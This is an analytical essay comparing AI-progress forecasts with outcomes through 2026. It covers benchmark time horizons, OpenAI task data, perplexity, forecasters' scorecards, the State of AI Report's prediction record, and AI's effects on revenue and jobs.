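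But each method estimates only the effective compute that an automated coder would require. The AI Futures Model then calculates when a company will have that much, using the same assumptions about computing power and research progress for all three methods. If those assumptions are too optimistic, all three dates will be too early. The revenue method also relies on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the model assumes rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute. The team used Anthropic's version of the index to correct the growth rate of uplift as well.

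Kokotajlo chose the inputs for every method, so his general view of AI progress could have influenced all of them. He and his co-authors acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards estimates that confirmed their existing views.

Averaging three methods with equally large errors reduces the typical error by 42% if the errors are independent, but by only 14% if their correlation is 0.6. Kokotajlo was therefore right to become only slightly more confident, though "independently" was too strong a word.

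He saw further support in the grading of *AI 2027*, which gave him dates between mid-2027 and early 2028. But the grade includes time horizons, revenue and the speed-up from AI, which the three methods had already used, so it adds little new evidence.

### Naam's comparison with real work

If benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do at work, most of these forecasts could be wrong in the same direction. *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) made a sceptic's case in September against recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of its successors. In November, Naam compared forecasts based on benchmarks with figures from inside OpenAI and Google.

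| | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Length of real tasks that AI completes 80% of the time | 16 minutes | 9 minutes |
| How many times longer the index-based estimate is | 33 | 41 |
| Length that this ratio implies | About 9 hours | About 6 hours |

Naam calculates that the original *AI 2027* scenario overestimated the length of real tasks by a factor of more than 100.

Naam's comparison depends on how the companies measured success. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes an AI classifier that judged whether agents had completed researchers' requests. OpenAI grouped tasks by the estimated time a person would need and left out cases with uncertain outcomes. Naam then raised the resulting task length to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. He says these adjustments don't much affect his overall conclusions.

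Part of the gap may come from whose working time each measure uses. METR bases its task lengths on newcomers, who took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's own maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates assume experienced staff, they will be much shorter for the same task. Naam accepts that this could explain a tenfold difference. The remaining gap would be about threefold for OpenAI and fourfold for Google, or seven to eight months of progress if task lengths double every four months.

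The growth rate matters more, because fast enough growth would eventually close even a hundredfold gap. Naam says the length of tasks OpenAI's agents complete at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. A second OpenAI report, published in November and also titled *Research acceleration*, allows a rough check of this claim. The last two rows of the table come from fitting METR's success curve to the two published rates for each month, treating the tasks in the two groups as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long.

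| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied task length at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied task length at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October figure for 80% success matches Naam's and is barely higher than March's. But the task length at 50% success more than doubled over the same period, at a rate of about once every five months. That is faster than METR's original trend of seven months and somewhat slower than recent estimates of around four. Progress can therefore look slow or fast in the same data, depending on the success rate used.

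The 50% result is also more reliable than the 80% result, because the 80% figures extend the curve to tasks far shorter than those in the table. Rounding in the published percentages could put October's 80% figure anywhere from about 12 to 21 minutes. The gap in level is also smaller at 50%. GPT-6 Astra's reported time horizon of about a working week is 18 times as long as 2.2 hours, just within the range that METR found between contractors and maintainers.

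Naam's choice of 80% is still defensible, because an agent that fails half the time is of little use when checking its work takes nearly as long as doing it. But a 50% success rate can save a lot of work if a quick test exposes the failures.

Changes in the mix of tasks make the growth rate harder to interpret. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor training runs but only 25% of requests to write code for running and serving models. If those were the only two tasks, and monitoring rose from a fifth of requests to two-fifths, the overall success rate would rise from 36% to 47% even if the agents did not improve. Between January and August, agents did notably more monitoring and technical help, both of which they do well. But researchers also delegated more of the longer and higher-level tasks, which could lower the success rate. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют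 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, repeats OpenAI's warning that staff may have changed what they delegated as the models improved.

METR had made some of Naam's points before he did. In January 2026, it warned that time horizons differ between fields by orders of magnitude, with those for visual computer use 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and research tasks. Witkin notes that METR's original paper listed five systematic differences between its tasks and real ones, including automatic scoring. These warnings are good evidence that METR didn't hide the gap, but they don't address Naam's claim that the gap is growing, which matters most to people who extend the trend.

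The AI Futures Project partly addresses this problem by preferring coding uplift, which concerns actual work at AI companies. Forecasters who use it don't need to assume that a 10-hour benchmark task resembles 10 hours of research. However, the project's growth rate is based on staff surveys, and Anthropic has not published task data like OpenAI's that could confirm them.

Sceptics can also be wrong together. Hanania relies on Naam's chart, and Marcus cited Naam approvingly in May in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. Naam's November figures depend heavily on OpenAI's classifier and its estimates of human working time. A mistake in either would spread through the sceptics' arguments, as a mistake by METR would spread through the forecasts they criticise.

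### Different conclusions from the same data

Forecasters who share a measurement still disagree about the future. In August 2025, Greenblatt used METR's data to argue that progress had been only somewhat faster than usual, and that the very large jump he had thought possible had not happened. Naam and Kokotajlo draw nearly opposite conclusions about 2027 from the same chart.

Members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel also disagree widely, although they all see the same past data. Murphy and colleagues asked how much of the revenue from newly approved American drugs in 2040 would come from drugs discovered with AI. A quarter of the experts expected more than half, and another quarter expected less than 10%.

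This is good evidence that the panelists don't simply copy a trend line. It can't show how strongly their errors are correlated, since people who disagree about the size of a change can all underestimate it. Once enough questions have resolved, the institute can estimate the correlation by checking how often the same panelists miss in the same direction.

The best protection against a shared error is an indicator that can give a different result from the others. A company's version of an existing index offers little protection. OpenAI's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index shows its models improving by 16.4 points a year, while Epoch AI estimates 14 points a year for leading models generally. However, OpenAI says its models score higher on its version than on Epoch AI's.

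Perplexity is more promising. It measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. OpenAI published a series of its own results in November 2026, which Zvi discusses in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Perplexity differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, although the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by nearly 30 points over that period. It improved greatly between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2.

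Zvi concludes that most of OpenAI's progress up to late 2025 came from later stages of training, which perplexity doesn't capture, and that the first stage has since begun to improve again. The researcher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the series is a measurement artefact, and OpenAI concedes that it tested the models on only a small amount of text. Kokotajlo and Cotra welcomed the release. Forecasters will need results from more than one company before they can extrapolate from perplexity, but OpenAI's results already show a long plateau during a period when the benchmark index grew steadily.

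## Whether forecasts made after 2022 were more accurate

A fair comparison of forecasts from before and after 2022 would use similar horizons and measures, which the forecasters had fixed in advance. It would count every question they answered, not only the famous early misses and the good forecasts of 2025, because people remember a 38-point miss on one benchmark and forget the three ordinary results beside it. It would also apply one reference forecast, such as "no change", to both periods to show whether the later questions were easier.

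No published study appears to meet all of these conditions. Epoch AI covered every question in the AI 2025 survey and gave the starting values, but it had no matching survey from before 2022. Prieto scored every clearly resolved question in the Metaculus tournament that Open Philanthropy commissioned, but he stopped in June 2023.

The table lists some of the existing forecasts. In the oldest, from 2016, Nobel laureate and neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted that computers would replace radiologists within five years, according to Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026).

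| Made | Forecasters | Horizon | Measure | Forecast | Outcome | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Hinton | 5 years | Radiologists' jobs | Gone | Still there | Too much |
| 2016 | AI Impacts survey | 10 years | AI writes good school essays | 2026 | By 2023 | Too little |
| August 2021 | Hypermind crowd | 10 months | MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | Too little |
| August 2021 | Hypermind crowd | 10 months | Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | Too much |
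| Mid-to-late 2022 | Superforecasters | About 3 years | Olympiad gold medal in mathematics | 2.3% chance | Happened | Too little |
| Winter 2024–25 | AI 2025 survey | About 1 year | SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% | Too much |
| Winter 2024–25 | AI 2025 survey | About 1 year | Cybench | 62% | 82% | Too little |
| Winter 2024–25 | AI 2025 survey | About 1 year | Revenue of three AI companies | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too little |
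| Winter 2024–25 | AI 2025 survey | About 1 year | Americans who name technology as the top problem | 2% | 0.6% | Too much |
| April 2025 | *AI 2027* | 17 months | Largest AI company's revenue | $38 billion | About $65 billion | Too little |
| Late 2025 | Expert panel | About 1 year | LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) | 14% | At least 33% | Too little |

Forecasts missed in both directions before and after 2022. The table also covers only some forecasts, and very few of the early ones can be matched to a later one with the same horizon and kind of measure.

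### Benchmark forecasts a year ahead

Three of the forecasts are similar enough to compare because each predicted a benchmark score about a year ahead. The next table gives their errors in log-odds, which account for scores being limited to between 0% and 100%, alongside the errors from predicting no change.

| Benchmark | Score when asked | Forecast | Result | Error | Error of "no change" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
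| MATH, 2021 | 6.9% | 12.7% | 50.3% | 1.9, too low | 2.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified, 2024–25 | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.5, too high | 1.2 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2025 | About 7% | 14% | At least 33% | At least 1.1, too low | At least 1.9 |

Measured in odds, the MATH forecast was off by a factor of seven, the LiveCodeBench Pro forecast by at least three and the SWE-bench Verified forecast by 1.7. The later forecasts also did better against the simple rule of predicting no change. Their errors were 44% of that rule's error for SWE-bench Verified and 57% for LiveCodeBench Pro, compared with 74% for the MATH crowd.

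Any of these three figures, which appear to show progress, could easily have come out differently. If the MATH question had resolved a day earlier, before Google published Minerva, the crowd's forecast would have been 0.7 too high instead of 1.9 too low.

The relevant set in LiveCodeBench Pro had only 15 problems, so solving one more or one fewer would change the error by about 0.3. If Todd's reported result of 53% is correct, the error is 1.9, the same as for MATH.

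Whether the 88% forecast for SWE-bench was too high or too low depends on the source. It was too low by Stanford's AI Index, in which the best score rose from 60% to nearly 100% in a year, according to The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026). Stanford's figure and the other source's may cover different dates or use different scales.

Each of the three forecasts also came from a different crowd, so nobody can separate the effect of the year from the effects of the crowd and the benchmark.

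Including more of the questions improves the comparison a little. Hypermind asked about four benchmarks in 2021. AI 2025 asked about five, four of which have percentage scores; scores on the fifth, RE-Bench, can exceed 1.

| | Hypermind, 2021 | AI 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in log-odds | 1.9, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 | 1.0, 0.6, 0.5, 0.03 |
| Mean | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Median | 0.31 | 0.56 |

The AI 2025 respondents had a lower mean error than the 2021 crowd but a higher median error. Without MATH, the 2021 crowd's mean error falls to 0.25, less than half that of the AI 2025 respondents. But scores moved a great deal in 2025, so this smaller error doesn't make the 2021 crowd better. A forecast of no change would have missed the four later results by 2.2 on average, so the AI 2025 respondents anticipated about three-quarters of the movement. A full comparison would need the same calculation for all four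 2021 benchmarks.

The date a survey closes can matter as much as the year. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* notes that OpenAI's o3 had already passed the early respondents' median forecast for FrontierMath by the end of 2024, a year before the question was due. Their median was about 11%, an error of 1.7. If the survey had closed before the o3 announcement and its other medians had stayed the same, its mean error would have been nearly 1.0, well above Hypermind's.

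### Todd's scorecard

In his October 2026 review, Todd compared 18 months of results with forecasts by superforecasters, the public, AI researchers, company leaders and himself, a wider range of forecasters than any single tournament covers. For most groups, he compared the median forecast with the latest figure. For his own forecasts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, he also checked whether the result fell inside his stated interval.

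By his ranking, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. He counts *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts.

His own record is mixed. In March 2025 he published an article arguing that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility. It included some figures for the end of 2026 that assumed the trend would continue. He now judges about three of those figures to be on track and three or four too slow, though he had not meant them as formal forecasts. Of the five panel forecasts he reviews, three are within his intervals so far. One of these, $225 billion for the combined revenue of the leading AI companies at the end of 2026, may prove too high. The two misses, on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, were much too low.

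The size of the FrontierMath miss is uncertain. The gap between his forecast of 32% and September's score of 94% is 3.5 in log-odds, but the 94% is almost certainly from the corrected test. If a third of the original problems were faulty, the same system would have scored about 63% on the original test, and the error would be about 1.3. The choice of test version affects the error more than any apparent change in skill since 2021.

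Todd gives two main reasons for his misses. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he could not tell whether it would stay fast, so he often put his forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also treated every percentage point of a score as equally hard to gain. He says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then became more accurate.

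This is a rare example of a forecaster who names a mistake, changes the method and reports a better result. However, it is one person's account of his own work, and the corrected forecasts had been open for less than ten months when he wrote it. The fast trend continued during that period.

His ranking is lenient with company leaders, in addition to the bias that comes from checking questions before they close. He says readers would have been wise to assume that whatever the leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months. An event that takes 18 months instead of six arrives at a third of the promised pace, well below the 65% pace that the AI Futures Project gave its own scenario when grading it.

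The target dates for the leaders' boldest predictions had not yet arrived, either. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* cites Anthropic's March 2025 statement to the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Anthropic defined this as systems at least as capable as Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. If such systems don't arrive by then, the leaders should drop in the ranking.

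Other public predictions can't be scored because no result could settle them. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of statements by named people, quotes Metaculus co-founder Anthony Aguirre as saying that humanity has "about a year or two left to decide" whether to replace itself with machines.

Todd's most dramatic example is from mathematics, where he names Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as one of the few people to predict the breakthroughs of 2026. Marcus had called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy". Schmidt deserves credit, but we can't tell much about how often he is right from one correct prediction picked out after the event.

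Researchers in AI Impacts' survey gave AI a 50% chance of solving a major open problem by 2054, and the evidence that this date was too late has become stronger since Todd wrote. Zvi's *AI #196* reports that Claude and Levent Alpoge have proved the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize problem. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Anthropic has cut it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. It could still be argued that AI didn't solve the problem alone, since Alpoge took part.

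### The State of AI Report since 2018

The State of AI Report provides a longer series of predictions from outside the forecasting groups. Nathan Benaich, who runs the investment firm Air Street Capital, publishes it every autumn. Each edition since 2018 has ended with predictions for the next twelve months, and the following edition grades them. State of AI Report (2026) gives the full record.

| Edition | Graded | Hits | Partial hits | Misses |
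|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 2019 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 2020 | 8 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| 2021 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 2022 | 9 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| 2023 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 2024 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 2025 | 10 | 2 | 5 | 3 |

The record shows no sign of improvement. In the 2018 to 2021 editions, 16 of 30 forecasts were full hits (53%), compared with 17 of 39 (44%) in the 2022 to 2025 editions. With half credit for partial hits, the figures are 58% and 56%. If the 2022 edition is counted in the earlier group, the share of full hits falls further, from 54% to 40%, but chance could easily explain either drop.

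Almost all of the fall comes from the 2025 edition, which had only two full hits. The Korean blogger Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points to a stated grading rule that may help explain this. When a prediction has several parts, Benaich's team now grades every part, not just the easiest. For example, the 2025 edition predicted both that a major retailer would make more than 5% of its online sales through AI agents and that advertising spending on such agents would reach $5 billion.

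Earlier grades were sometimes generous. According to State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), the 2021 edition predicted that a small model would match the best image classifier with a tenth of its parameters. The team counted a hit for a model that fell about a point short with a fifth of the parameters. It gave another hit for research that had only made "progress in this direction". In 2023 the team predicted that a large AI company would acquire a maker of chips for running models, then broadened the wording to "acquires or builds" before awarding a hit, although it says on its site that it never edits a prediction after publication. It also gave a hit to its prediction that an AI-generated song would reach the American top ten, partly because one had reached number 27 in Germany.

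Regrading those four as misses gives the earlier editions 14 hits out of 30 and the later ones 15 out of 39, so the comparison barely changes. Anyone can redo this count because the team publishes its reason for every grade, which few other forecasters do.

A hit rate is a weak measure of accuracy because it can change when the questions get easier or harder. Astral Codex Ten points out that even 100% is unimpressive if the questions are as easy as whether the sun will rise. The State of AI team says in its own defence that it mostly predicts unlikely events. The team doesn't attach probabilities to its predictions, so nobody can calculate a Brier score or test its calibration.

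The format also hides underestimates of AI progress, the kind of error that benchmark forecasters found in their own records. Most of the predictions say that something will happen within a year, so they can fail only if events are too slow. If AI moves faster than expected, they still count as hits. The team finds that its misses are mostly about timing. In 2023, for instance, it predicted a $1 billion training run and marked that as a miss a year later, though it came true afterward.

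Benaich (2026) says in *The State of AI Report 2026* that he has invested in AI companies since 2013, and *The Year AI Went Industrial* notes that he acknowledges unspecified conflicts of interest. An investor may gain from predicting a boom and from a reputation for seeing it early. When he announced the latest edition, he mentioned three past predictions, all of them correct. The full record is less flattering, particularly on investment, his own field. With half credit for partly correct predictions, the team scored 75% on industry and 38% on investment for predictions up to 2024, though only four were about investment.

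The newest list ends with the prediction "AGI 2027". Lee objects that it has no definition, although the team's own rule requires a named event, a threshold and a deadline, so whoever grades it next year will have to decide what it meant.

### Revenue, productivity and jobs

Forecast accuracy differs more clearly by subject than by year. One common view is that forecasts were right about AI's abilities but wrong about its effects. Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, credits those who said AI would improve quickly but asks where the growth and job losses are.

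Revenue doesn't fit that view. Even the AI 2025 respondents, who expected unusually fast progress, predicted only about half of the revenue that followed. *AI 2027* slightly underestimated revenue for 2025 and was much further off by September 2026.

In the earlier Metaculus tournament, errors on economic indicators were in the opposite direction, though they were small and may have been due to chance. Those indicators depend on far more than AI, so the change of direction may have more to do with the indicators than with the forecasters.

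Too few productivity forecasts have been scored to compare periods. According to The Decoder, the AI Index reports gains of 14% to 26% in customer support and software development, and weaker or even negative effects on tasks that need more judgement, but there are no matching predictions to compare with these results. The developers in METR's first trial did make a prediction, and got even the direction wrong. For the economy as a whole, Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. They have been right, but a forecast of no change would have been right too.

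Hinton's forecast about radiologists is a useful warning for predictions about jobs, because he was partly right about the technology. He now says there are around a hundred approved AI systems for interpreting scans. But he had assumed that faster reading would mean fewer radiologists, and instead cheaper scans led hospitals to do more of them. His picture of the job came from one former student who only read scans and never talked to people. Townhall, an opinion site, uses the story to argue against regulating AI, but one mistake about one profession is weak evidence for that argument.

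Later data on software jobs are less reassuring. The AI Index found that employment among American developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen nearly 20% since 2024, while the number of older developers kept growing. AI may not be the only cause of the decline.

In late 2025, people with up to a year's experience made up about 7% of new hires at 15 leading technology companies, down from 15% in 2023. The median forecast from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel was that the share would stay close to 7% through 2040. The first of these forecasts, for 2026, resolves soon and will test whether people can predict such changes.

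### Whether the method or the trend deserves the credit

Forecasters who extended the fast trend of 2024 did well in 2025 and 2026 because it continued or sped up. Todd's forecast, a compromise between that trend and the slower one before it, did badly for the same reason. The compromise was a sensible response to the short run of data available in early 2025, and it would have been more accurate than the other forecasts if progress had returned to its earlier pace.

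Progress on the MATH benchmark slowed in the second year of the Hypermind contest. Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd made good forecasts for that year in July 2022, before most of the groups had adopted their new methods.

Cotra's 2020 report, the most ambitious extrapolation of the earlier period, had mostly sound assumptions. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits it with recognising that more computing power would keep producing better AI, and with treating better algorithms as a multiplier on that power. But its central date was in the 2050s, about twenty years later than the post's writer now finds plausible. In 2023 Tom Davidson added the possibility that AI would speed up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043, still too late by the writer's estimate.

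AGI has not arrived by the definitions these forecasters use, so calling a forecast "twenty years too late" only compares it with other forecasts. If progress stalls, Cotra's original date could still prove accurate.

A change in who makes the forecasts can also look like an improvement in method. The AI 2025 respondents were mostly early in their careers and expected human-level AI soon, and such a group should do well when progress is fast. Yet respondents who expected it later were no worse at forecasting the benchmarks, so the group's accuracy evidently didn't depend on expecting it soon. This comparison can't show what the same people would have predicted in 2021.
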